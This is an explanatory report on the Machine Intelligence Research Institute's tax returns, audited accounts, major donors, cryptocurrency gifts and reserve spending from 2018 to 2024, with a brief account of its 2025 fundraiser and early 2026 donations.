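# MIRI's Form 990 filings and reserves, 2018 to 2024

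## MIRI and how to read its tax returns

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research charity in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It dates from 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013, according to an older version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. For most of its history it did technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. From about 2022 it moved towards public communication and policy. Past and present donations pay for nearly all of this work. By late 2024 MIRI counted 4,488 distinct donors since its founding, ten of whom had given $500,000 or more. It employed 28 people during 2024, and its board had five voting members.

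### What a Form 990 contains and when it appears

Most of what an outsider can learn about MIRI's money comes from Form 990, the yearly return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It is an information return, in which a charity reports on itself rather than calculating a tax bill. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require a charity to file the full form if it takes in at least $200,000 in a year or holds at least $500,000 in assets at the end of one. Smaller charities may file a shorter version, and private foundations file a different form. MIRI held more than $9 million in assets at the end of every year from 2018 to 2024, so it had to file the full form each year.

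The form has twelve parts, followed by lettered schedules that depend on what the organisation does. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 describes the organisation's main programmes in a paragraph each, names its officers and best-paid staff with their pay, breaks down its revenue and spending, and lists what it owned and owed at the start and end of the year. The schedules cover lobbying, grants to individuals and the sources of public support, among other things. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury.

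The information in these returns arrives late. A charity whose books close on 31 December must file by 15 May, as the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* explains, but can request an automatic six-month extension. MIRI used nearly all of that time for 2024. Its chief financial officer signed the return on 7 November 2025, ten days before the extended deadline in the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates*. By then, MIRI's spending from January 2024 was 22 months old.

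The extended deadline for the 2025 return was 16 November 2026, according to the tax software company TaxAct's *e-Filing* guide. No public copy had turned up by early December 2026, but MIRI may still have filed on time, since a return can take a while to reach the IRS and then the public databases. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which its auditors signed on 15 July 2026, give year-end net assets of $12,369,862. 2024 is therefore the latest year for which both a return and an audit are available.

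### Seven years of returns

The figures below come from the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page in Nonprofit Explorer, a database of IRS filings maintained by the US news organisation ProPublica. If a charity later amends a return, the database may not reflect the change.

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Revenue less expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
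| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $2,047,849 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | −$1,293,302 | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $124,200 | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $18,752,929 | $29,612,703 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | −$3,422,384 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | −$5,019,766 | $19,657,902 |
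| 2024 | $595,907 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | −$4,973,788 | $15,242,215 |

Two large cryptocurrency gifts make up most of the contributions in the 2021 row. Contributions exceeded total revenue that year because MIRI lost $495,133 on assets it sold, and a loss on a sale counts as negative revenue.

Later returns can also mislead readers about 2021. In the 2024 return, the five-year table of gifts in Schedule A lists $5,307,865 for 2021, about $20.5 million less than the figure above. Schedule A tests whether a charity draws enough of its support from the public. Charities are supposed to leave "unusual grants" out of the table, which presumably explains the difference.

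### Why net assets do not follow from revenue and expenses

Net assets are what a charity owns minus what it owes. At the end of 2024, MIRI reported assets of $16,493,789 and liabilities of $1,251,574, which leaves net assets of $15,242,215. This is not the same as money in the bank, because the assets include about $1.1 million for the right to use a rented office. The future rent on that office makes up most of the liabilities and roughly cancels out this amount.

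It would be natural to expect each year's net assets to equal the previous year's plus revenue less expenses. In the table they never do. For 2024, starting from $19,657,902 and subtracting the deficit of $4,973,788 gives $14,684,114, which is more than half a million dollars short of the reported total. Part XI of the return closes the gap:

$19,657,902 − $4,973,788 + $558,101 = $15,242,215

The extra $558,101 is an unrealised gain, a rise in the value of investments that MIRI still held at the end of the year. Suppose a charity buys a share for $100 and the price reaches $110 by 31 December. If the charity keeps the share, its net assets rise by $10, but Form 990 doesn't count the $10 as revenue until the charity sells. The whole gain since purchase then counts as revenue in the year of the sale, including any part from earlier years. Revenue also excludes unrealised losses, so a charity's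 net assets can fall in a year when its revenue covered its expenses.

This matters for MIRI because it invests in equity securities, such as shares. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024 put its investments at $12,582,579, all of it in such securities. The accumulated unrealised gain on them rose from $1,341,953 at the end of 2023 to $1,900,055 a year later, and that increase is the $558,101, within a dollar of rounding. So by the end of 2024, about $1.9 million of MIRI's net assets had never been counted as revenue on any return.

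The same subtraction for the other years leaves gaps ranging from −$2,430,357 in 2022 to +$1,301,048 in 2021. Most of this probably comes from market movements, which ProPublica's summary does not show. Part XI also has lines for donated services, corrections to earlier years and other changes. These were all zero in 2024 but may not have been in other years.

Cryptocurrency followed a different rule until the end of 2024. MIRI recorded donated coins at their value on the day of the gift, wrote them down if they lost value permanently, and did not write them up if they rose. At the end of 2024, its coins were on the books at $136,083. A new accounting standard required market value from 1 January 2025, and the switch added $201,261 to opening net assets, according to MIRI's 2025 accounts. The coins had been worth about two and a half times their stated value. The difference is small next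 to $15.2 million, but it means the 2024 total slightly understates what MIRI had.

### Donor restrictions

A donor restriction is a condition that the giver sets on what a gift may pay for or when the charity may spend it. At the end of 2024, MIRI held $8,990,523 in net assets without donor restrictions and $6,251,692 with them. Of the restricted amount, $6,085,297 carried only a time restriction, so MIRI could spend it on any of its work once the restriction ended. The remaining $166,395 was for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

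A restricted gift counts as revenue in full when the charity records it, even if the money is for use over several years. A large multi-year gift therefore produces a large surplus and then a run of deficits, even if the charity spends the money exactly on the donor's schedule. When a restriction expires, the charity moves the money from the restricted column to the unrestricted one, and total net assets stay the same. MIRI moved $3,066,425 in this way in 2024. Most of that money, including $2.5 million under time restrictions, had counted as revenue in an earlier year, so it is not part of 2024 revenue. The rest came from the $310,550 in new restricted income that MIRI recorded in 2024, some of which it released the same year. The deficits of 2022 to 2024 did reduce MIRI's net assets, but they are not by themselves evidence that MIRI was spending more than it had planned.

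### How the audited accounts differ

MIRI also publishes yearly financial statements, which an independent accountant examines and gives an opinion on. Its website lists full audits from 2016 onwards and more limited reviews for 2012 to 2015. The audit is usually available before the tax return. The 2024 audit is dated 4 June 2025, five months before MIRI signed that year's return.

MIRI's audited financial statements and its Form 990 show the same year-end net assets but different revenue. For 2024, revenue is $2,065,433 in the audit and $1,534,913 in the return. Both figures are correct because they follow different rules. Under general accounting rules, auditors count a rise in the value of investments as income even if the investments haven't been sold. They also subtract the fees MIRI pays its investment managers from investment income, whereas the return lists those fees as expenses.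 In 2023, MIRI also had the use of office space that someone lent it free of charge. The auditors counted the rental value as a gift, but Form 990 excludes donated facilities from revenue.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue in the audit | $2,974,646 | $2,065,433 |
| Less unrealised gains | −$910,574 | −$558,101 |
| Less donated office space | −$224,584 | $0 |
| Plus investment fees | +$23,556 | +$27,581 |
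| Revenue in the return | $1,863,044 | $1,534,913 |

Expenses differ for the same reasons, though by less. The audited total for 2024 is $6,481,120, and adding the $27,581 in fees gives the return's $6,508,701. For 2023, the return's expenses are still $7,132 higher than the audit's after adjusting for the office space and the fees, but this difference is too small to matter for any of the totals here.

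Figures from the tax return and the audit should not be mixed. For 2024, the return shows a deficit of $4,973,788 and the audit shows a fall in net assets of $4,415,687, but only the audit figure includes the gains on MIRI's shares that year. The return is better for tracking gifts and spending over many years and for finding the pay of named individuals. The audit is better for seeing how much of the money was restricted and in what way, since the return gives only the two totals.

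### What the public return leaves out

The first gap is the donors' identities. Charities report their larger contributors to the IRS on Schedule B, but they generally do not have to make the names or addresses public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Most public information about MIRI's donors comes from MIRI and the donors themselves. The current version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000 but does not give the amounts. Three are listed only as anonymous investors in Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ETH.

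A reader also can't learn much about the research from the returns. In the 2024 return, MIRI describes its research programme, on which it spent $3,249,354, in a few lines and the titles of three publications. It describes its outreach, on which it spent $1,758,513, at about the same length and names three media outlets. These descriptions are up to date, as they cover research on regulation and AI policy, which MIRI had moved to by then. The standard descriptions that MIRI reuses are less reliable, and someone who relied on them would miss the change of strategy altogether. In the notes to the 2025 accounts, MIRI still gives its method as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", which fits its older work much better than its spending in that year.

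Form 990 and the audit also omit spending by project. Form 990 sorts costs by type, such as salaries, rent and travel, and by function, meaning programmes, management or fundraising. The audit also divides each type of programme cost between research and outreach, and shows, for instance, that $2,304,577 of the 2024 salaries went to research. MIRI's management allocates salaries using estimates of how staff spent their time. The 2024 return lists $119,058 under "research grant" and $161,478 under "prizes and awards", both for individuals in the United States, but the schedule for such payments does not require the recipients' names or a description of their work.

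## Where the money came from

MIRI received about $46.9 million in contributions from 2018 to 2024. Roughly 60% of that money came from three gifts made in 2020 and 2021. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave about $7.7 million, an anonymous investor gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth $4.4 million. From 2022 to 2024, contributions from all donors totaled $3.4 million.

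### Donors up to 2020

MIRI received $5.5 million in contributions in 2018, $4.5 million in 2019 and $7.6 million in 2020, which made up at least 95% of its revenue each year. The returns don't include donors' names. The best public substitute is MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of people and organisations that have given at least $5,000 and agreed to appear on it. In November 2021 it had fewer than 200 names, out of 4,473 contributors since MIRI's founding.

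Open Philanthropy, which works with the foundation Good Ventures, had given the most on the list, $14,758,050. Buterin had given $5,411,216, most of it that May. The next largest recent donors were the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, with $1,101,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, with $1,085,447. Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems, had given $773,137, and the software developer Loren Merritt $750,000. The Thiel Foundation had given $1,627,000, but less than $500 of that since 2015.

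Two of the larger individual donors were also on MIRI's board. Edwin Evans had given $564,197 and Blake Borgeson had given $350,492. ProPublica lists both as unpaid directors or officers in every year from 2018 to 2024.

These are lifetime totals, and they include matching funds that a donor's gift attracted, so they can't be divided among the years in the returns. They show that much of MIRI's support came from a few donors even before the cryptocurrency gifts. Thousands of people had given money, but one institution had given about nine times as much as any other donor on the list except Buterin.

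MIRI held a formal fundraiser in 2019 and did not hold another for six years. Contributions in 2019 were the lowest of the three years, and MIRI spent $1.3 million more than its revenue. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant more than made up for the drop in contributions.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was for about $7.7 million over two years, the largest contribution MIRI had received up to then. It made up more than half of what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI by November 2021. Earlier grants made up the other $7.1 million or so.

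MIRI cannot have recorded the whole grant as revenue in 2020, because its contributions from all donors that year totaled $7,629,217, slightly less than the grant. It must have recorded some of the money later, probably in 2021. Apart from the two cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI took in $5.3 million that year, far more than the $1.6 million it raised from all donors in 2022.

If the grant was split evenly, about $3.85 million of it fell in each year, and other donors gave about $3.8 million in 2020 and $1.5 million in 2021. The 2021 figure is close to the total for 2022, which makes an even split plausible, though the returns do not confirm it. If the split was even, ordinary giving to MIRI had already fallen by more than half in 2021, a drop that does not show in the headline figure of $25.8 million.

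MIRI's balance sheets also suggest that it recorded large grants as the instalments fell due. At the end of 2018 it was still due only $219,000 in pledges and grants, and it had $424,083 in restricted net assets, according to the copy of its return on Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes tax filings. A charity that recorded multi-year grants in full at the start would usually show larger amounts for both. The anonymous 2021 gift was different because MIRI had all of the money from the start.

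### The cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021

MIRI announced both gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The larger was 3,001 MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MKR tokens gave their holders a say in running MakerDAO, a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issues a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value).

The donor allowed MIRI to use at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The announcement mentions no condition on what MIRI could use the money for. In its newsletter that month, MIRI compared the arrangement to "a multi-year grant".

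The donor was a cryptocurrency investor who had already given MIRI $1.01 million in ETH. The new gift brought the total to about $16.6 million from this donor, who overtook Open Philanthropy as MIRI's largest supporter.

MIRI has given two dates for the earlier donation. The 2021 announcement dates it to 2017, while the current list of major donors on MIRI's website lists an anonymous Ethereum investor as giving "in 2018 and 2021". The tax return makes 2017 more likely. According to Civic Intelligence, MIRI reported only $208,943 in non-cash gifts for 2018, so the $1.01 million in ETH can't have arrived that year unless a payment service converted the coins to dollars first.

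Buterin unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 ETH the day before the announcement. MIRI valued the gift at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per coin. He had previously given more than $1 million, including a large donation to the 2017 fundraiser. MIRI announced no limit on when it could spend this gift.

At the time, MIRI ranked Buterin's gift as the third-largest contribution to its research, behind the MKR gift and the 2020 grant. Together, the two cryptocurrency gifts were worth more than all contributions MIRI had received in the previous three years.

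### How the gifts appear in the accounts

MIRI seems to have recorded the MKR gift at about half a million dollars more than the sale raised, based on the time-restricted amounts at each year-end in the notes to its audits. MIRI's *Independent Auditor’s Report* (2024) gives the amounts for 2022 and 2023, and the next two audits give those for 2024 and 2025.

| End of year | Time-restricted net assets |
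|---|---:|
| 2022 | $11,085,297 |
| 2023 | $8,585,297 |
| 2024 | $6,085,297 |
| 2025 | $0 |

The balance fell by exactly $2.5 million in 2023 and again in 2024, as the donor's terms allowed. If MIRI released the same amount in 2021 and 2022, the original value of the gift follows:

$6,085,297 + (4 × $2,500,000) = $16,085,297

MIRI booked the donated tokens at their value on the day of the gift, which was $492,468 more than it got for them, so it recorded a loss when it sold them. The booked value works out to about $5,360 per token and the sale price to about $5,196, a loss of about 3%. The price may have slipped before the sale, or selling so many tokens may have pushed it down.

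The figure of $16,085,297 is an inference, but it passes a demanding check. Adding Buterin's ETH gives the value of both gifts:

$16,085,297 + $4,378,159 = $20,463,456

The same number is the gap between the 2021 contributions on that year's return and the figure for 2021 in Schedule A of the 2024 return:

$25,771,321 − $5,307,865 = $20,463,456

The two results agree to the dollar, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so MIRI must have left exactly these two gifts out of Schedule A.

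Other figures from the 2021 return fit as well. They appear on Intellispect, a site that publishes data from charities' filings:

- MIRI reported $20,584,938 in non-cash gifts, which covers the MKR and the ETH with $121,482 left over for smaller donations.
- It reported a loss of $495,133 on asset sales. The MKR would account for all but $2,665 of this.
- It ended the year with $13,968,747 in restricted net assets. After one release of $2.5 million, $13,585,297 of the MKR gift should have remained, and money for specific projects could easily make up the other $383,450.

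MIRI also appears to have sold all of Buterin's ETH within the year. At the end of 2021 it listed $126,637 in securities that were not publicly traded. A year later it had cryptocurrency on its books at exactly the same amount, all of it in Stellar lumens and Ripple. Since the MKR accounts for nearly the whole loss on asset sales, MIRI probably sold the ETH for close to its recorded value.

MIRI did not subtract its loss on the sale of the MKR from the restricted balance. As a result, the restriction ended on $6,085,297 in 2025, although only $5,592,829 of the gift remained under the announced terms. From 2021 to 2024, MIRI's restricted net assets therefore included $492,468 that was not backed by money from the donor. Total net assets were correct, but the audit reported $9.0 million in unrestricted net assets at the end of 2024, when the figure would have been about $9.5 million under the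 announced terms.

### The public-support test

MIRI had a reason to leave the two gifts out of Schedule A, whose public-support test helps determine whether an organization is a public charity or a private foundation. A charity passes if public support makes up at least a third of its total support over five years. One that falls short can still qualify with as little as 10% if its other circumstances show that it is publicly supported.

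Under the test, an individual's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support for the five years. Gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities count in full. Investment income counts toward total support but not public support, so a charity that relies on income from its savings will score lower.

On its 2024 return, MIRI calculated the result for 2020 to 2024 as follows:

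| | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Gifts and grants, without unusual grants | $16,327,484 |
| Less large donors' gifts above the 2% limit | −$4,378,600 |
| Public support | $11,948,884 |
| Total support, including $1,741,506 in investment income | $18,068,990 |
| Public support as a share of total support | 66.13% |

The 2% limit came to about $361,000 per donor. MIRI passed the public support test with almost twice the required share, down from 74.27% the year before.

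If the two cryptocurrency gifts had been included, MIRI would probably still have passed, but narrowly. The gifts would have raised total support to about $38.5 million and the limit to about $771,000 per donor. If neither donor gave anything else in those five years, only about $1.5 million of their $20.5 million would have counted as public support. The public share would then have been about 35%, or somewhat higher, since more of other large donors' gifts would have counted under the new limit.

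MIRI could score 66% for public support without having a broad base of donors. When a rich individual gives through a public charity, the charity is the formal donor, so the money can count in full. Intellispect lists small grants to MIRI from several organisations that pass on money at their clients' suggestion, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Schwab Charitable. The return does not show how much of MIRI's public support arrived this way.

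### Why contributions fell after 2021

Contributions dropped to $1.60 million in 2022, $1.20 million in 2023 and $0.60 million in 2024. By 2024 they made up 39% of MIRI's revenue, and MIRI earned more from its investments than donors gave it. The audits divide contributions into grants and other gifts, and for the last two years they also show how much came without donor restrictions.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
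|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grants and contracts | $936,227 | $922,000 | $422,338 |
| Other contributions | $662,330 | $278,992 | $173,568 |
| Total | $1,598,557 | $1,200,992 | $595,906 |
| Free of donor restrictions | not given | $279,992 | $285,906 |

The total halved between 2023 and 2024. The whole fall was in restricted grants, which went from $921,000 to $310,000, while unrestricted funds stayed at about $280,000.

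Most of the restricted money in 2023 was probably for AI Impacts. Apart from the yearly $2.5 million from the MKR gift, MIRI released $993,445 from restrictions in 2023, $72,445 more than it received in restricted grants. The balance it held for AI Impacts fell by exactly $72,445. So donors gave MIRI very little for its own work in 2023. The $279,992 in unrestricted gifts would have covered about two weeks of that year's spending.

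In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it hadn't needed to ask for donations because the large gifts of 2020 and 2021 had left it with enough money, and because it had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. It had planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, but called it off when it found that it still had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it started a fundraiser. It asked for donations anyway, partly to learn how much support its new work would attract.

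This explanation fits the figures. MIRI had almost $24 million in net assets at the end of 2022, and a charity in that position would struggle to persuade donors that it urgently needed more. MIRI still sought money, however. It spent $134,589 on fundraising in 2022 and $158,442 in 2023, according to its audits, with most of the 2023 amount going to staff time. The total fell to $22,430 in 2024.

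The accounts can't show how much MIRI would have raised if it had asked. MIRI did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. It thought the new work might be easier to fund, since the case for it was simpler and the public had become more interested in the dangers of AI. But it warned that weak support would force it to "drastically change our plans".

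Open Philanthropy was the most important of those earlier funders, and there is no sign that it gave again in these years. Its grants to MIRI totaled just over $14.7 million as of July 2022, according to a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement (EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). A later version of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, with 4,596 contributors, lists $14,758,050, the same as in November 2021, but the other totals at the top of the list are also unchanged, so MIRI may not have updated them. However, the grants in the audits for 2022 to 2024 add up to less than $2.3 million, much of it restricted, so MIRI cannot have received another grant close to the size of the 2020 one in those years.

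It is not clear from these records whether Open Philanthropy declined to renew its support or MIRI never asked. When MIRI returned to fundraising in 2025, its contributions and grants rose to about $2.3 million, according to its 2025 audit. That was nearly four times the 2024 figure but only half of what it had raised in 2019.

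## How the reserves were spent down

After 2021, MIRI paid for most of its work out of savings. From 2022 to 2024, it had $5.3 million in revenue and $18.7 million in expenses, and its net assets fell by almost half, from $29.6 million to $15.2 million.

### Runway

Runway is the number of years a charity could keep going on the money it already has:

runway = reserves ÷ yearly spending

MIRI spent $6,508,701 in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $15,242,215, a runway of 2.3 years at that rate of spending. The table gives the same calculation for each year, using totals from ProPublica, and a second version that divides by the following year's spending instead.

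| End of year | Runway at that year's spending | Runway at the next year's spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 2019 | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 2020 | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 2021 | 4.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 2022 | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2023 | 2.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 2024 | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |

The choice of spending figure matters most when a charity is growing or shrinking quickly. MIRI's reserves at the end of 2018 would have lasted 2.4 years at that year's spending rate, but only about a year and a half at the 2019 rate, because expenses rose by 65%. In 2022 the runway got slightly longer even though net assets fell by $5.9 million, because MIRI cut its spending by more than a fifth.

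The formula also leaves out new income. If MIRI had kept running its 2024 deficit of about $5.0 million a year, its $15.2 million would have lasted just over three years.

Counting restricted money changes the runway even more. Unrestricted net assets alone would have covered 2.3 years of spending at the end of both 2021 and 2022, 1.5 years at the end of 2023, and 1.4 years at the end of 2024. So about half of the runway in 2021 and 2022 was money MIRI could not yet spend freely, most of it from the MKR gift. But excluding all restricted money is too strict, because another $2.5 million of that gift became available each January.

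The time limit probably had little effect on how much MIRI spent. MIRI ended each year from 2021 to 2024 with at least $8.99 million in unrestricted net assets, more than it spent in any of those years.

### Where the $14.4 million went

Net assets fell by $14,370,488 between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. Deficits account for 93% of this.

| | Revenue less expenses | Other changes | Change in net assets |
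|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | −$3,422,384 | −$2,430,357 | −$5,852,741 |
| 2023 | −$5,019,766 | +$917,706 | −$4,102,060 |
| 2024 | −$4,973,788 | +$558,101 | −$4,415,687 |
| Total | −$13,415,938 | −$954,550 | −$14,370,488 |

The other changes are almost entirely unrealised gains and losses. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) gives an unrealised loss of $2,430,345 for 2022, which accounts for all but $12 of that year's figure. MIRI had about $12.0 million in investments at the start of 2022, so its investments lost roughly a fifth of their value. The unrealised gain for 2023 was $910,574, which accounts for all of that year's figure except the $7,132 mismatch between the return and the audit.

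MIRI's reserves shrank from 2022 to 2024 because it spent far more than donors gave. Its investments lost money in 2022 but gained about $825,000 over the three years. According to the audits, investment income, after fees and including unrealised gains and losses, was −$2.14 million in 2022, +$1.54 million in 2023 and +$1.42 million in 2024.

### What the reserves were made of

MIRI used up its cash first and left its investments mostly alone.

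| End of year | Cash | Equity securities | Cryptocurrency, as stated in the accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | $17,241,726 | $12,045,003 | $126,637 |
| 2022 | $13,718,247 | $9,883,400 | $126,637 |
| 2023 | $8,268,913 | $11,376,520 | $126,085 |
| 2024 | $2,194,323 | $12,582,579 | $136,083 |
| 2025 | $2,188,006 | $9,344,901 | $196,385 |

The 2021 figure for securities is inferred from MIRI's 2022 cash flows. Adding it to the other assets implied by the same accounts gives exactly the total assets on the 2021 return.

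Cash fell by $11.5 million in the two years to the end of 2024. MIRI's securities holdings grew over the same period, partly because it bought about $670,000 more in securities than it sold, probably by reinvesting dividends, and otherwise because prices rose. MIRI (2024) described the holdings in its December update as a broad mix of US and foreign stocks and bonds. The audit classifies all of them as equity securities, perhaps because MIRI held its bonds through funds.

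The reserves became riskier as securities rose from about 41% of MIRI's cash, securities and cryptocurrency at the end of 2021 to 84% at the end of 2024. Another fall like the one in 2022 would have cost MIRI about $2.5 million, or four to five months of spending. The remaining cash would have lasted about four months.

MIRI therefore had to start selling securities. In 2025 it sold $5.7 million and bought $1.0 million, according to its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, and its cash was almost the same at the end of the year as at the start. After two good years in the market, the securities sold for $1.06 million more than MIRI had paid for them.

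Most of these reserves had come from cryptocurrency, but MIRI held very little of them in that form. Its coins were worth only about $337,000 at the start of 2025, even at market prices.

### Why the audit shows only $8.7 million as available

Charities have to disclose how much money they could use for general spending within a year. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) puts this at $8,719,652. MIRI reached the figure by adding up its cash, investments, cryptocurrency and pledges from donors, and subtracting all its restricted net assets:

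$14,971,344 − $6,251,692 = $8,719,652

It makes sense to subtract the $166,395 for AI Impacts. But the other $6,085,297 was the last part of the MKR gift, which became spendable in 2025, within the twelve months that the disclosure covers. Subtracting only the AI Impacts money gives a better estimate of what MIRI could use in 2025:

$14,971,344 − $166,395 = $14,804,949

MIRI had done the same a year earlier, when it said $10.8 million was available for 2024 but left out a further $2.5 million of the gift that would become spendable that year.

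The method also makes the trend misleading. At the end of 2025, after the time restriction had ended, the same calculation gave $11,953,059. Money available within a year therefore appeared to grow by $3.2 million during 2025, even though net assets fell by $2.9 million.

### The two-year goal

MIRI aims to keep at least two years of reserves. In December 2025, when it launched a fundraiser, it said that with a reserve of this size it can hire people and start long projects with more confidence, and doesn't have to put fundraising ahead of other work (MIRI, 2025).

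MIRI's runway goal used to be lower. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI set its targets by working out how fast it could grow while keeping 1.5 years of runway. It expected to enter 2019 with only about nine months of runway if it grew as planned and raised nothing beyond a grant instalment it was already due. It actually entered 2019 with about 1.5 years of runway at that year's spending, but fell short of even this lower goal at the end of 2019 and 2020.

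Gifts in 2021 raised MIRI's reserves to more than twice the goal it later set. Much of that money sat unspent because the donor of the MKR gift did not let MIRI spend all of it before 2025. MIRI's unrestricted net assets were only slightly above two years of spending.

### MIRI's forecasts and the results

MIRI published forecasts of its spending and reserves in December 2024 and December 2025, and it spent more than forecast both times.

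| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 spending | December 2024 | $5.6M | $6.5M |
| Reserves at the end of 2024 | December 2024 | $16M | $15.2M |
| 2025 spending | December 2024 | $6.5M–$7M | $7.66M |
| 2025 spending | December 2025 | $7.1M | $7.66M |
| Reserves at the end of 2025 without new donations | December 2025 | $10M | about $10.6M |

The results for reserves are net assets, which may differ slightly from the measure MIRI was forecasting. The result for the end of 2025 also excludes the $1.8 million that donors gave in that December's fundraiser.

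The error for 2024 is surprising because MIRI published the forecast on 2 December and can hardly have spent an extra $900,000 in the last four weeks of the year. MIRI has not published an explanation. It may not have had up-to-date accounts, or it may have been forecasting something narrower than total expenses. In 2024 it released $566,425 that had been restricted to particular projects, such as AI Impacts. A forecast that covered only MIRI's own work would have left out most of this, which would explain more than half of the gap.

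The higher spending also changes how the statement that MIRI had "just over two years" of reserves looks in hindsight. On MIRI's own numbers the statement was correct, and even a little cautious:

$16M ÷ $7M = 2.3 years

$16M ÷ $6.5M = 2.5 years

MIRI's actual net assets covered 1.99 years of spending at the actual 2025 rate, so MIRI was almost exactly at its two-year minimum when it decided it could do without a formal fundraiser. The decision was still reasonable, since a charity that drops just below a two-year target is not about to run out of money. But it left little room for the growth MIRI was planning, and a year later the expected reserves were down to 15 months of the next year's budget.

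### Questions about budgets

People seem to have argued little in public about whether MIRI held too much or too little money. The closest example is an exchange about how MIRI decides what to do with its money, in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the EA Forum version of the appeal.

One commenter asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and thought that secrecy might be acceptable to large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason for the lack of detail, and that MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual projects that each had a small chance of success, without justifying every one at length. The employee wrote that donors who wanted to pay for a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

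The commenter objected that other charities, such as the research group Rethink Priorities, also change what they work on but still have to show funders what past projects cost and achieved. The employee, giving a personal view and not MIRI's official position, replied that MIRI sets its budget by asking whether a project is worth doing and then looking for the money. Besides its core administration, the employee said, MIRI usually has "a preexisting pool of resources that can be more or less freely allocated".

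The 2021 gifts let MIRI change its strategy and hire new teams without first persuading anyone to fund them. The drawback was that few outsiders had a reason to examine its plans closely between 2021 and 2025, and by the time it needed donors again, it had several years of spending to account for. Donors could see from the accounts how fast MIRI was spending, but not what each project had cost. The commenter's request therefore seems reasonable both to donors who follow others' lead and to large funders, even if some projects are hard to judge in advance.

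### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI set its fundraising target by working backwards from the two-year goal. Its budget forecasts for 2026 had a median of $8 million, including between $0.6 million and $1 million for new staff, and ran to more than $10 million at the upper end. Two years at the median would cost $16 million, and MIRI expected to have $10 million:

(2 × $8M) − $10M = $6M

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker, had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations, so MIRI needed $4.4 million from other donors. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million.

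Donors gave $1,802,437, enough to secure the whole match. The total was $3,402,437, or 57% of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). (The post also gives the total as $3,409,437, but the donations and the match add up to the lower number.) Only $514,853 of the donations arrived before 25 December, and $582,427 came on the last day of the year.

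MIRI called this the strongest fundraiser in its history, but it fell well short of what MIRI had said it needed. MIRI suggested that a weak cryptocurrency market in late 2025 may have reduced giving from people who had supported it during earlier booms.

About 350 people donated. The 155 who had given before provided 62% of the money, and the 195 new donors provided 38%. MIRI had been asking since 2024 whether its old supporters would pay for communications and policy work. Some clearly would, but not on the scale of its budget, since the donations, excluding the match, would cover less than three months of spending in 2026.

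### How 2025 ended and what came next

MIRI finished 2025 with net assets of $12,369,862. That year it spent $7,655,642 and took in $4,582,028, including $2.3 million from contributions and grants and $1.8 million from investments. At that rate of spending, its net assets would last 1.6 years.

These figures exclude most of the SFF match. Contributions and grants from all sources came to $2,289,956 in 2025, and subtracting the fundraiser's direct donations leaves less than $500,000. MIRI must therefore have recorded at least $1.1 million of the match in 2026.

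MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest. But in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to reach the original target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz is a co-founder of Facebook and of Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner, but MIRI names him personally as the donor. The anonymous donor may be the Ethereum investor MIRI now lists among its largest contributors for 2026.

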